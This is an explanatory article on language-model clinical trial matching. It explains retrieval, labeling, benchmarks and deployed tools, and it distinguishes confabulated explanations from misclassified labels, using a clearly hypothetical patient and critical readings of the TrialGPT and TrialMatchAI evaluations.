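# Confabulation and misclassification in clinical trial matching with language models

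## How does a language model judge whether a patient fits a trial?

A clinical trial tests a drug or another intervention on people who share certain characteristics. The trial's written plan, or protocol, lists these characteristics as eligibility criteria. Participants must meet the inclusion criteria and must not meet any of the exclusion criteria. Finding enough people who fit is hard. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 22.7% of interventional cancer trials end early, about a third of them because of recruitment problems.

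Since about 2023, research groups and hospitals have used large language models for part of the work of matching patients to trials. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. The model receives a patient's record and a trial's criteria. For each criterion, it produces a label (met, not met, not enough information or not applicable) and a short explanation. A wrong label can send an unsuitable patient towards a trial or keep a suitable one out, and an explanation can include a finding that is not in the patient's record.

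### Prescreening

Language models do this work during prescreening, a check of existing records for patients who might qualify, made before anyone approaches them. *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs* (Wornow, Lozano and colleagues, 2024) reports that a research coordinator can need up to an hour per patient to do this by hand, partly because over 80% of the relevant information is in free text, such as progress notes and radiology reports, where database queries work badly. Screening for simple trials is faster. *Recruitment principles and strategies for supportive care research in pediatric oncology* describes one study in which nurses screened about 25 patients a day in 56 minutes, though the estimated staff time for each patient who joined was 98 minutes.

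Prescreening does not admit anyone to a trial. In *Aspirin versus placebo for the treatment of venous leg ulcers*, nurses first prescreened patients on aspirin use, wound size, and the duration or history of the ulcer. Staff then invited the likely candidates and gave them at least 24 hours to consider taking part. Staff ran the full eligibility check only after a patient had consented, and a doctor had to confirm the result before prescribing the trial drug. The protocol in *Social anxiety and MDMA-assisted therapy investigation* likewise places the physician's examination, the electrocardiogram and the laboratory tests after the consent meeting.

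Formal screening can therefore produce new facts about a patient, whereas prescreening relies on what is already in the record. A false match, a patient whom the system wrongly reports as eligible, still goes through formal screening, which takes staff time and may disappoint the patient. A false rejection usually goes uncorrected, because nobody contacts the patient or checks the decision later.

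### An invented patient

In this hypothetical example, Mrs. Lind is 61 and has breast cancer that has spread to her liver. Her oncologist is considering a trial of a drug against HER2, a growth-promoting protein that some breast tumours carry in excess. Such drugs can weaken the heart, so the trial requires a minimum left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Doctors usually measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

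| Criterion | What her record contains | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion 1: HER2-positive breast cancer that has spread | Pathology report and liver scan showing both | Met |
| Inclusion 2: earlier treatment with trastuzumab, an older HER2 drug | Notes on eight cycles of it | Met |
| Inclusion 3: ejection fraction of at least 50% | A request for an echocardiogram, but no result | Not enough information |
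| Exclusion 1: metastases in the brain | A clear brain scan from last month | Not met |

Published error rates can refer to patient-criterion pairs (Mrs. Lind judged against one row of this table) or patient-trial pairs (Mrs. Lind judged against the whole trial).

### What the search step selects

A matching system starts with the patient's record and trial descriptions, most of which come from the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Many systems first clean up both texts, for instance by mapping "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" so that different wordings match. A search then selects the text the language model will read. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and in trial matching the term can refer to two quite different searches.

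A search for trials suits a doctor who has one patient and thousands of trials to choose from. *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes TrialGPT, a system built at the US National Institutes of Health. A language model turns the patient's note into up to 32 keywords, ordered by importance, and the system runs each keyword through two search engines, one that matches words and one that matches meaning. A trial at rank r for keyword number i gets 1 / (i × (r + 20)) points from each engine, and the system adds up the trial's points across all keywords and both engines. A trial that tops both lists for the first keyword gets 2/21 points for it, about 0.095, while topping both lists for the fifth keyword adds a fifth of that. When GPT-4 wrote the keywords, the 500 highest-scoring trials included 86% of the relevant ones on average.

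*TrialMatchAI* (Abdallah, Nakken and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with smaller, openly available models. It first narrows a registry of more than 26,000 trials by searching for both words and meaning. A small model (Gemma-2-2B) then reorders the results, and a larger one (Phi-4) labels and explains each criterion. TrialGPT 2.0, the 2026 successor to TrialGPT, skips this kind of search unless there are more than 1,500 trials.

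The other search looks inside the patient's record. A hospital that wants to fill one particular trial already knows the criteria, but each patient may have years of notes. Wornow and colleagues split the notes into pieces of up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A small, cheap model converts each piece and each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each criterion, the system finds the pieces with the closest numbers and passes only those to the larger model. The motives are cost and, at least for the models of that period, a hard limit on input. *Utilizing Large Language Models for Enhanced Clinical Trial Matching* gives the limit as 16,385 tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 32,768 for GPT-4. RECTIFIER, a hospital system tested on about 3,000 private records with notes spanning three years, also searches within the record.

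Even specialists confuse searching a registry for trials with searching a patient's record for relevant passages. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (Morrison, Sushil and Young, 2025) defines retrieval as extracting relevant portions of patient records, but illustrates it with a pipeline that searches for trials. If a registry search misses a trial, the model never judges the patient against it, but if a record search misses a passage, the model still judges the patient, without that evidence. If Mrs. Lind's record did contain an echocardiogram result and the search missed it, the model would have no more to go on than if nobody had done the scan. The review adds that record search can lose the order of events, so a five-year-old heart measurement may reach the model with nothing to show its age.

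### Explanations and labels

Once the texts are selected, TrialGPT sends the model two requests for each patient-trial pair, one with all the inclusion criteria and one with all the exclusion criteria. For each criterion, the model writes an explanation, then the numbers of the relevant sentences in the patient's note, and finally the label. The designers put the label last so that it would build on the written reasoning. This may not help, as Wornow and colleagues found that asking for a rationale made the labels slightly less accurate. They kept the rationale for the benefit of human reviewers.

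A model's judgement depends partly on which labels it can use. TrialGPT allows four for each criterion, including "not enough information", which is the right answer for Mrs. Lind's heart function. The system of Wornow and colleagues allows only "MET" and "NOT MET", and the model is instructed to answer "NOT MET" when it can't judge from the record. A model following that instruction would give Mrs. Lind the same label as a patient with a failing heart.

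### From labels to a verdict

The strictest way to combine the labels is also the simplest. Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Discovery*, a survey of the field, write it as a rule with three outcomes:

- If the patient meets at least one exclusion criterion, the patient is ineligible.
- Otherwise, if the patient fails at least one inclusion criterion, the trial is irrelevant to the patient.
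- Otherwise, the patient is eligible.

A single criterion can therefore rule a patient out, even if she meets all the others. The rule also accepts only a yes or a no for each criterion, so someone has to decide beforehand how to count a missing value. Mrs. Lind's ejection fraction is missing. Counting it as a failure would wrongly reject her if a scan would have shown 58%, while counting it as a pass would wrongly match her if the scan would have shown 40%.

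Ghosh and colleagues maintain that clinical experts follow this rule strictly when they make the final selection. Morrison and colleagues object that requiring a perfect score on every criterion often excludes patients who could still be eligible in practice, and they cite a study in which giving more weight to the important criteria produced better matches. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Whoever enrols the patient must follow the protocol, but at prescreening the labels are provisional and the record is incomplete, so a strict rule can exclude an eligible patient because of missing information or a wrong label.

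Most systems that search for trials therefore rank them. TrialGPT calculates the percentage of criteria with each label and also asks the model for overall scores for relevance (0 to 100) and eligibility (−100 to 100). Mrs. Lind would meet two of the three inclusion criteria, fail none and meet no exclusion criterion, so the trial should rank high on her list, with one inclusion criterion still undecided. TrialGPT 2.0 also lists missing information under a separate heading.

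### Measures and test sets

To score a system, researchers compare its output with a reference standard, the labels that experts hold to be right. Four measures recur, given here for whole patients:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly eligible patients whom the system reports as eligible.
- Specificity is the share of truly ineligible patients whom it reports as ineligible.
- Precision is the share of patients reported as eligible who really are.
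- Accuracy is the share of all judgements that agree with the reference standard.

Accuracy makes a system look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the others. In the TREC 2022 test set, experts judged 11% of the patient-trial pairs eligible, so a program that always answered "not eligible" would be 89% accurate without matching any patient to a trial. For ranked lists, researchers more often report precision among the first ten results.

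Most published figures come from a few public test sets. Two of these, SIGIR and TREC, are named after a research society and an evaluation conference for search technology. Their figures below are for the versions that Jin and colleagues used.

| Test set | Patients | Average patient text | What the experts labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| n2c2 2018 | 288 | 2,711 tokens | 13 criteria per patient |
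| SIGIR 2016 | 58 | 89 words | Patient-trial pairs |
| TREC 2021 | 75 | 156 words | Patient-trial pairs |
| TREC 2022 | 50 | 110 words | Patient-trial pairs |

The SIGIR and TREC notes are case descriptions about a paragraph long, so a model can read each one whole. Only n2c2, a challenge for programs that process clinical text, uses real de-identified records, with two to five per patient, all from people with diabetes. It is also the only one of the four with expert labels for individual criteria, so anyone who wants to check a model criterion by criterion on the other three has to recruit experts.

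The n2c2 labels also have weaknesses. The two medical experts who annotated each patient had an agreement of 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The dataset also has no label for missing information, so a system could score perfectly without recognising that a record is incomplete. *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records* (Spasic, Krzeminski and colleagues, 2019) reports that a missing value for glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar, counts as "not met" by default, while the ability to speak English counts as "met" unless the record contains evidence against it.

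### Tools in use in 2026

Doctors already use such tools. TrialMatch, which the physicians' network Mednet developed with a $2 million contract from the US National Cancer Institute, opened to oncologists in August 2026. A doctor describes a case in plain language and receives a list of trials that are enrolling. According to Mednet's *TrialMatch* page, the tool gives a reason for each match and considers cardiac function among other details, so Mrs. Lind's oncologist could type in an ejection fraction if one were available. SWOG, a cancer research network, is studying the tool for six months. Its announcement, *TrialMatch* (2026), lists whether the tool makes oncologists more aware of trials and whether they refer more patients as the study's two questions, and does not list the accuracy of the matches.

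Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, launched PRISM across its health system in January 2026. PRISM uses patients' electronic health records to match them to clinical trials. The company Triomics built it on OncoLLM, its language-model pipeline for cancer care. Mount Sinai plans to evaluate and publish the results. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center has announced that it will introduce Triomics' platform in two phases, which should eventually cover all of its trials.

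## What is a confabulation here, and how does it differ from a misclassification?

A matching system produces a label and an explanation for each criterion, and either can be wrong while the other is right. A misclassification is a label that differs from the experts' label. A confabulation, which much of the literature calls a hallucination, is a claim in the explanation that the patient's record either contradicts or does not address. A reviewer can find a misclassification by comparing the two labels, but finding a confabulation takes much longer because the reviewer has to check the explanation against the record.

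### Four combinations

Mrs. Lind, the invented patient, has had eight cycles of trastuzumab (inclusion criterion 2), but her record contains no result for the ejection fraction of at least 50% that inclusion criterion 3 requires. A system could produce any of these outputs for her:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation supported** | Criterion 3: "Not enough information. An echocardiogram was requested, but there is no result." | Criterion 3: "Not met. There is no ejection fraction in the record." |
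| **Explanation unsupported** | Criterion 2: "Met. She had eight cycles of trastuzumab, and her ejection fraction stayed at 60%." | Criterion 3: "Met. Her echocardiogram showed an ejection fraction of 60%." |

Most people who worry about these systems are thinking of the bottom right cell, where an invented number leads to a wrong label. In the top right cell, the label is also wrong but the explanation is entirely true, so a coordinator who reads the explanation has a fair chance of noticing that the label doesn't follow from it.

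The error in the bottom left cell is harder to notice. Mrs. Lind did have the trastuzumab, so "met" is correct, but nobody has measured her heart function. A coordinator who reads that explanation might assume her heart function has been checked and stop looking for the missing scan.

A test that scores only labels counts a right label with a wrong explanation as a success. Suppose a system labels 100 criteria and gets 90 right. Its accuracy is 90% whether all 90 explanations are sound or none are. Researchers who study the system's mistakes usually start from the ten wrong labels, so they don't see the other 90 explanations. Ghosh and colleagues point out that these cases are hard to report unless somebody also evaluates the explanations of correct predictions. They suspect that the model is using a shortcut it learned in training.

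A model that invents missing values can score well or badly depending on which labels the reference standard allows. Suppose a trial requires an ejection fraction of at least 50%, and 100 patients have no value on record, but 90 of them would meet the requirement if scanned. A model that invents a value of 60% for every patient and answers "met" is wrong all 100 times if the experts' label is "not enough information". If the reference standard allows only yes and no, and its answers come from later scans, the same model is 90% accurate. The ten patients it gets wrong have weak hearts and are the ones the criterion is meant to protect.

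### The taxonomy of Ghosh and colleagues

Studies of trial matching have sorted errors in incompatible ways. Several count "incorrect reasoning" and "lack of knowledge" as separate types, although a lack of knowledge often leads to incorrect reasoning. Jin and colleagues used four types for TrialGPT, and other groups used three or six. According to figures Ghosh and colleagues collected, den Hamer and colleagues (2023) attributed 91.3% of the errors of an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to incorrect reasoning and 2.2% to insufficient knowledge. Nievas and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned Llama models for the task, attributed 55% of errors to lack of knowledge. The models differed, but part of that gap is probably due to the studies labeling similar errors differently.

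Ghosh and colleagues therefore sort errors by where they occur. The model makes information isolation errors when extracting facts from the record or the trial's criteria, and reasoning errors when drawing conclusions from those facts. In an inconsistency error, the explanation doesn't match the label. The examples below are invented, and some add a detail to Mrs. Lind's record.

| Class | Sub-type | Example | Confabulation? |
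|---|---|---|---|
| Information isolation | Missed or wrong term | Her notes use the brand name Herceptin; explanation: "no trastuzumab on record" | Yes |
| | Wrong number or unit | A liver metastasis of 12 mm becomes 12 cm | Yes |
| | Wrong time | An ejection fraction from 2019 becomes her current one | Yes, although the number is real |
| | Missed negation | "No brain metastases" becomes "brain metastases" | Yes |
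| Reasoning | Insufficient explicit data | Her notes list TCHP, a drug combination that includes trastuzumab; the model answers "not enough information" because the word "trastuzumab" is missing | No |
| | Lack of self-assessment | Her pathology report gives a HER2 score of 3+, which is positive; explanation: "3+ is a negative result" | Disputed |
| | Premature decision | A criterion requires the investigator's opinion that she is fit for treatment; the model answers "met" before any investigator has seen her | Only if the explanation contains an invented opinion |
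| Inconsistency | Right explanation, wrong label | "There is no ejection fraction in the record", with the label "not met" | No |
| | Wrong explanation, right label | Trastuzumab criterion "met", with an invented ejection fraction in the explanation | Yes |

"Insufficient explicit data" covers cases in which an expert could reach a conclusion from the record but the model does not, because it never learned the relevant fact, fails to recall it or fails to infer it from context. "Lack of self-assessment" means that the output contradicts explicit information in the model's input. The model may have recalled a medical fact incorrectly, or recalled it correctly but not applied it to the patient.

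A model can also make an information isolation error about the trial. If it misreads "at least 50%" as "at most 50%", it may describe Mrs. Lind perfectly and still give her the wrong label, which is a misclassification without a confabulation about the patient.

The taxonomy has no separate class for pure invention. The invented ejection fraction of 60% fits best under premature decisions, since there was no passage to misread. The explanation "there is no value on record, but it is probably normal" also fits there, and both may come with the label "met". A reviewer can see from that explanation that a scan is missing, but has no reason to ask for one after reading "60%".

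### Where the boundary is disputed

Clinicians often infer things that nobody has written down, so a rule that treats every inference as a confabulation would wrongly include much sound clinical reasoning. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Smart Trial*, which tested seven open-weight models on posts from Reddit forums about colon and prostate cancer. Annotators used each user's posts to mark the criteria of real studies as "true", "false" or "unknown". One user mentioned having chemotherapy for colon cancer, and a model concluded that the user was between 18 and 95 years old because chemotherapy is typically a treatment for adults. The annotators had chosen "unknown", and the paper lists the model's output as an example of incorrect reasoning.

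The model's argument is poor, since many children with leukaemia have chemotherapy. Its conclusion is much better, because colon cancer is very rare in children and most oncologists would assume that the writer was an adult.

The annotators themselves were more willing to infer an answer in some cases than in others. For the colon cancer study, they mostly answered "unknown" when asked whether a user could understand and sign a consent form. For the prostate cancer study, they rarely chose "unknown" when asked whether a user was unable to give written consent, which Zhou and colleagues describe as straightforward to determine. The evidence in both cases was forum posts. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with the annotators on 80% of users for the colon cancer criterion and 10% for the prostate cancer one. The model mostly answered "unknown", so the difference was largely due to the annotators'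 willingness to infer.

In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) reproduce a case in which a patient with chest pain denied having edema, a swelling caused by trapped fluid. The model wrote in its summary that she denied leg swelling. They class this as a hallucinated symptom because edema can affect any part of the body. But a patient with no edema anywhere has none in her legs, and many doctors would have written the same summary.

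One way to settle such cases is to have the model label its inferences. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a matching system in which language models read the texts and a separate logic program derives the decision. VERDICT marks each fact as observed (the record contains evidence for it), imputed (a stated rule supplies a default value) or unresolved. It also records the basis for each imputed value. Under this scheme, "adult, assumed because she has colon cancer" is an imputation that a reviewer can accept or reject, while "She is 54" would be a confabulation if the record gave no age.

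People also disagree about what to check the explanation against. Suppose Mrs. Lind's record contains an echocardiogram result, but the search step leaves it out, and the model then writes that there is no ejection fraction on record. A checker who reads only the retrieved passages will approve this explanation, but one who reads her whole record will see that it is false. What matters for Mrs. Lind is her whole record, so checking against it is better, although it takes more work.

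### Broader definitions of hallucination

Most recent work on medical hallucination uses a wider definition than trial matching needs. The definition in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), "unfaithful information that is not fully grounded or verifiable", is fairly close to the narrow sense but does not specify what the information should be grounded in. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), which examines the reasoning that models write out before they answer, counts claims "unsupported by the input or medical knowledge" as hallucinations. This includes the false statement about the HER2 score of 3+, which is an error about medicine, not about Mrs. Lind. The paper treats omissions and incomplete reasoning as two categories separate from hallucination.

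The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) defines hallucination more broadly. Its eight categories of medical hallucination include invented test results, misread notes, invalid inferences from correctly read evidence, and the omission of clinically important information. An explanation can therefore count as a hallucination for leaving out important information, even if it contains no false statements.

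Kim and colleagues define hallucination most widely, as "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content". They sort these instances into five clusters, including outdated references and incomplete chains of reasoning. The top right cell of Mrs. Lind's table would arguably qualify, since "not met" is misleading even when the explanation beside it is accurate. Misclassification would then be a kind of hallucination, and the two error rates could no longer be distinguished.

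These differences in definition change the measured confabulation rate. If a system wrongly answers "not met" for 20 patients because a test result is missing, and explains each time that the result is missing, its confabulation rate for those patients is 0% on the narrow definition and could be 100% on the widest. A hospital that compares published hallucination rates without comparing the definitions may therefore choose the worse system.

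### Where the errors start

Errors can first arise in the search of the patient's record, because a passage close in meaning to the criterion is not always relevant to it. A search for ejection fraction may return the request for an echocardiogram, a paragraph on the heart risks of trastuzumab and a note about a cardiology appointment. The result itself may appear only as "EF 45" in a table of measurements, which the search could easily rank too low. The model can then correctly report that the value is missing from the passages it received and still mislabel the patient.

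The search can also return the wrong passage. Mrs. Lind's record might contain a letter from 2021 with an ejection fraction of 62% and a note from last month with 45%. If only the letter reaches the model, it may explain that "her ejection fraction is 62%", and a reviewer who follows the reference will find that number. But the letter only shows that her ejection fraction was 62% in 2021. If both documents reach the model without their dates, it cannot determine which value is current.

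The model can be given the right passage and still misread it. Ghosh and colleagues, citing Nievas and colleagues, report that language models recognise medical terms and measurements well but still struggle with negations. Medical notes contain many negations because doctors write down what they have ruled out.

Dates seem to be at least as difficult. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes a system that turns mental health records into timelines. Human reviewers checked its output for 52 notes and found 608 timing errors; 50 of the notes had at least one. A language model that did the same check found 602 errors, but not the same ones. The model often accepted a date tied to the hospital admission for something that had been true long before the admission. These figures do not apply to trial criteria, because building a timeline requires a date for every event and so is more demanding than matching.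 But many criteria, such as a minimum gap since the last chemotherapy, do depend on timing.

When the passages contain nothing on the point, the model may answer "no" instead of "unknown". In Zhou and colleagues' example from the prostate cancer forum, the criterion was a documented gene variant linked to the disease. The model wrote that the post gave no information about such a variant, and concluded, "So the answer is 'No.'" In another case, the user's father had colon cancer and the post did not mention a diagnosis of the user's own. The model described this correctly but again answered "no" where the annotators had "unknown". Neither explanation contains an invented fact, so both errors are misclassifications without confabulation.

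The models in that study more often made the opposite error, answering "unknown" when the annotators had found an answer. With a plain prompt on the colon cancer posts, Qwen2.5-72B matched 97% of the annotators' "unknown" answers but only 9% of their "true" answers. A model that answers "unknown" this readily rarely invents a fact, but it leaves most of the work to a person.

Silence does sometimes mean no. If a record never mentions a heart transplant, a doctor will assume that the patient has not had one, because somebody would have written it down. The same doctor would not assume a normal ejection fraction from a record without a scan. The right treatment of silence therefore depends on the criterion, and test sets rarely spell it out. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* shows how much this matters. With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT disagreed with the official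 label on 59 of 363 patient-trial pairs from TREC 2021, and its developers traced every case:

| Source of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Different treatment of missing information | 31 |
| Official label reflected a trial's broader relevance, not strict eligibility | 14 |
| Misreading of the text | 10 |
| Criterion that nobody could decide from the record | 3 |
| Trial description without its inclusion criteria | 1 |

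Over half of these "errors" come from the test set's unstated rule about missing information. Some of them may be defensible judgements that differ from the reference standard.

Stating the policy for missing information in the prompt did not help much. The same work tested two matchers that reason in ordinary language, each with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Their decisions agreed with the researchers' chosen policy in 63% to 70% of cases when no policy was stated, and in 65% to 68% when the prompt included it. Agreement rose to between 71% and 81% when the researchers applied the policy to each missing fact separately and gave the matcher the results.

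Finally, the model can fill the gap with a typical value. Language models generate text from patterns in their training data. In medical writing, the words "left ventricular ejection fraction of" are usually followed by a number, often one near 60%, and much less often by a statement that nobody has done the scan. Kim and colleagues likewise attribute medical hallucinations to learned statistical correlations and to limits on the models' causal reasoning. An invented value of 60% is plausible and hard to spot because it is typical, whereas a reviewer would question a value of 12%.

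### What retrieval can and cannot fix

Retrieval helps most when the fact exists but is buried in years of notes. A good search gives the model the relevant sentence with less irrelevant text around it, which makes fabricated answers and misreadings less likely. Searching outside sources can also correct a model's incorrect medical knowledge, such as the error about the HER2 score. In tests by Kim and colleagues on a benchmark of medical questions, adding search could reduce hallucinations, but it worked less well when the retrieved text was hard to reconcile with what the model had already learned.

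A search cannot help when a patient's record lacks the information needed to judge a criterion. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Model-Based Modeling*, checked which criteria they could look up for 364 patients whom the Mayo Clinic had screened for five trials, most of them on Alzheimer's disease. Age and other demographics were available for every patient. Cognitive and genetic test results were available for none, and family history was available in only one trial, for 38% of its patients. These figures come from database queries and text matching, so the free-text notes may hold somewhat more. Cognitive tests are central to a dementia trial, and without these results, a model that must answer "met" or "not met" has to guess.

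Retrieval also does not prevent errors in the later steps. The model can still miss the "no" in a well-chosen sentence, or write a sound explanation and attach the wrong label to it. It cannot tell a scan result that the search missed from a scan that never took place. The system would output "not enough information" in both cases, although Mrs. Lind's oncologist should open the full record in the first case and order a scan in the second.

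## What did experts find when they checked the output criterion by criterion?

Papers on trial matching still cite two expert reviews for criterion-level accuracy. *TrialJev* (2026), which presents a newer system, gives 87.3% for TrialGPT and over 90% for TrialMatchAI. In each review, experts read the system's labels and explanations for about a thousand patient-criterion pairs. TrialGPT ran on GPT-4, and TrialMatchAI ran on a version of Phi-4 that its developers had trained further on medical reasoning. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures don't measure the accuracy of current systems.

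### TrialGPT: 1,015 pairs

Jin and colleagues sampled 105 patient-trial pairs from 53 of the 58 SIGIR patients, which gave them 1,015 patient-criterion pairs, or about ten criteria per trial. They explain in the journal's *Peer Review File* that they chose SIGIR patients so they could publish the annotations and still leave the TREC patients as an independent test set for other researchers. The SIGIR notes are short and GPT-4 read each one whole, so the review could not detect errors that come from searching a long record.

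Three physicians, all co-authors of the paper, received GPT-4's output for every pair. Each physician rated the explanation, marked the sentences in the note that were relevant to the criterion, and chose a label. Jin and colleagues combined the three opinions as follows:

| Item | Consensus rule |
|---|---|
| Explanation (correct, partially correct or incorrect) | Majority; if all three physicians differed, "partially correct" |
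| Relevant sentences | Every sentence that at least one physician marked |
| Label | Majority; if all three differed, discussion until they agreed |

By this consensus, 891 explanations (87.8%) were correct, 98 (9.66%) were partially correct and 26 (2.56%) were incorrect. GPT-4's labels matched the consensus for 87.3% of the pairs, while the individual physicians' labels matched it for 88.7% to 90.0%.

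The model therefore seems to come close to the physicians, but the comparison is biased in both directions. Each physician's vote helped form the consensus, which raises the physicians' scores. The physicians could also see GPT-4's output when they chose their labels, and people tend to accept plausible suggestions, which raises GPT-4's score. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

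GPT-4 was more accurate on inclusion criteria (89.9%, within the physicians' range of 87.6% to 91.6%) than on exclusion criteria (85.9%). When a patient clearly met an exclusion criterion, GPT-4 was always right. Most of its mistakes on exclusion criteria came from confusing "not excluded", "not enough information" and "not applicable".

Some of these confusions are harmless. If a trial excludes pregnant women, the label for Mrs. Lind, who is 61, could reasonably be "not excluded" or "not applicable", and she stays a candidate either way. Confusing "not excluded" with "not enough information" can matter a great deal. If nobody had scanned her brain, "not excluded" would hide that she still needs a scan. Both kinds of mistake lower the accuracy figure equally.

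GPT-4 also had to cite the relevant sentences in each note. The reference set contained every sentence that any physician had marked. Of the sentences GPT-4 cited, 90.1% were in this set (precision), and it cited 87.9% of the sentences in the set (recall). Its combined score was 88.6%, against 86.9% to 91.5% for the physicians. A physician could lose points only by missing sentences, because every sentence a physician marked was in the set.

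The citation scores cover only the 405 pairs for which at least one physician marked a sentence. In the other 610 pairs, the physicians found nothing relevant in the note, so GPT-4 should have cited nothing. The scores therefore leave out the pairs with no relevant finding, where a model is most likely to invent one.

### The 26 pairs behind the error types

Jin and colleagues then looked for the causes of error in the 26 pairs that the consensus had marked "incorrect". The case numbers below are calculated from the percentages they report.

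| Error type | Share | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reasoning | 30.7% | 8 | GPT-4 answered "not enough information" although the answer could be inferred from the note |
| Ambiguous label definitions | 26.9% | 7 | It confused "not enough information" with "not applicable" |
| Lack of medical knowledge | 15.4% | 4 | It missed, for example, that two terms were synonyms |
| Other | About 27% | 7 | Unclassified |

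These shares don't show what causes TrialGPT's wrong labels in general, because the table leaves out most of them. An accuracy of 87.3% on 1,015 pairs means 129 wrong labels, so at least 103 are missing from the table. The physicians had rated the explanations for those 103 as correct or partially correct. Even if all 98 partially correct explanations came with wrong labels, at least five wrong labels had explanations that the physicians considered fully correct.

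None of the three named types is a confabulation. In the largest group, GPT-4 declined to draw conclusions that the physicians thought the notes supported. If it invented any facts in these 26 pairs, it probably did so in the seven unclassified cases.

The explanation ratings don't give a confabulation rate either. An explanation could be rated "partially correct" because it omits a relevant fact or because it adds a false one. The rate would be 12.2% if all 124 explanations rated below "correct" contained an unsupported statement, and it could be zero if they all had other faults. The annotations are public, so other researchers could reread these 124 explanations and count those with unsupported statements.

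### TrialMatchAI: 950 pairs and 100 biomarker criteria

TrialMatchAI's developers counted confabulations. The figures below come from their 2025 preprint and may differ from those in the final version. According to Oslo University Hospital's *Publication in Nature Communications*, the journal published the study on 25 March 2026.

Abdallah and colleagues had experts review 950 randomly selected patient-criterion pairs from the synthetic TREC patients. The system uses different labels for the two kinds of criteria, and the preprint gives the percentage correct for each:

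| Inclusion criteria | Correct | Exclusion criteria | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 88.8% | Violated | 89.7% |
| Not met | 91.1% | Not violated | 96.9% |
| Unclear | 94.2% | Unclear | 98.2% |
| Irrelevant | 97.4% | Irrelevant | 97.3% |

The three lowest figures are for "met", "violated" and "not met", the labels that most affect whether a patient enters a trial. The summary figure of over 90% also includes easier cases, such as a pregnancy criterion for a male patient. The preprint's text does not give the number of pairs for each label, so it is unclear how much these cases raise the average.

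The wording also leaves unclear what each percentage is a percentage of. The 88.8% for "met" could mean that 88.8% of the criteria the model labelled "met" were labelled correctly. The other 11.2% would then be errors that made unsuitable patients appear to qualify. Or the figure could mean that the model recognised 88.8% of the criteria that patients met, in which case the other 11.2% would be errors that made suitable patients appear unqualified or uncertain. The difference matters to a hospital because formal screening corrects the first kind of error, but usually nothing corrects the second.

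TrialMatchAI's prompt probably helped its scores for "unclear". It instructs the model not to "infer, assume, or extrapolate" beyond the patient data, and to answer "unclear" when data are missing. The physicians in the TrialGPT review counted it as an error when GPT-4 failed to infer an answer. If TrialMatchAI's reviewers followed the prompt's rule, they would have counted the same behaviour as correct. Part of the difference between 87.3% and "over 90%" may therefore come from different grading rules rather than the models.

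#### Nine confabulations

The experts found nine confabulations in the 950 pairs, or 0.95%. Abdallah and colleagues define a confabulation as an explanation from the model that "did not correspond to the provided patient's information". This is close to the narrow definition of confabulation, but it leaves unclear whether a reasonable but unstated inference counts. For example, a reviewer could have accepted "adult, because she has colon cancer" or counted it as a confabulation.

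Misclassification was more common than confabulation. The accuracy figures imply between 17 and 106 wrong labels among the 950 pairs, depending on the mix of labels. Even if all nine confabulations led to a wrong label, at least eight wrong labels had some other cause.

TrialMatchAI's 0.95% is not comparable with TrialGPT's 2.56%, which covers explanations that were incorrect for any reason, including excessive caution. The TrialMatchAI figure covers only confabulations. The studies also used different sets of patients, instructions and reviewers.

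The count of nine confabulations is only as reliable as the experts' reading, and the preprint does not identify the experts, give their number or report how often they agreed. If only one person read each explanation, that person may have missed some confabulations. Even if the experts made no mistakes, nine cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

The preprint refers readers to a supplementary data sheet for these cases and to a public repository for the reviewed pairs, but Abdallah and colleagues' description of the repository does not list those pairs. The developers say confabulation remains a problem and call for a way for clinicians to flag errors.

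A low count was also more likely because the TREC notes are much shorter than a hospital record and the model could label a criterion "unclear" instead of guessing.

#### The biomarker criteria

For a test closer to real cancer care, Abdallah and colleagues used data from 52 patients with metastatic cancer at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. From the 20 trials that the system ranked highest for each patient, they selected 100 biomarker inclusion criteria that the model had labelled "met". Biomarkers here are molecular features of a tumour, such as a particular mutation. The experts agreed with 91 of the labels.

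This 91% is the precision of the label "met", meaning that when the model labelled a biomarker criterion "met", it was right 91 times out of 100. The test could not reveal missed matches because it included no criteria that the model had labelled "not met" or "unclear". If the model had also overlooked 60 biomarker criteria that these patients met, it would have recognised only 91 of 151 (60%), but the published figure would still be 91%.

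The experts also checked only criteria from trials that the system ranked in the top 20. The system ranks a trial higher when it labels more of the inclusion criteria "met", so a trial that it wrongly judged unsuitable was less likely to be included. If the model missed that a patient had the required mutation, for example, the experts might never have seen that error.

The patient texts had also been changed from the originals. The hospital's biomarker information came from its molecular tumour board's reports, written by specialists who interpret tumour tests. To protect patients' privacy, Abdallah and colleagues had Phi-4 rewrite this information without identifying details. The classifier is a fine-tuned version of the same model, so the style of the rewritten text was very close to its own. The rewriting may also have removed abbreviations and ambiguous phrases that would have caused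 errors in practice. An expert who compared the label with the rewritten text would not have noticed if Phi-4 had changed the meaning of a result.

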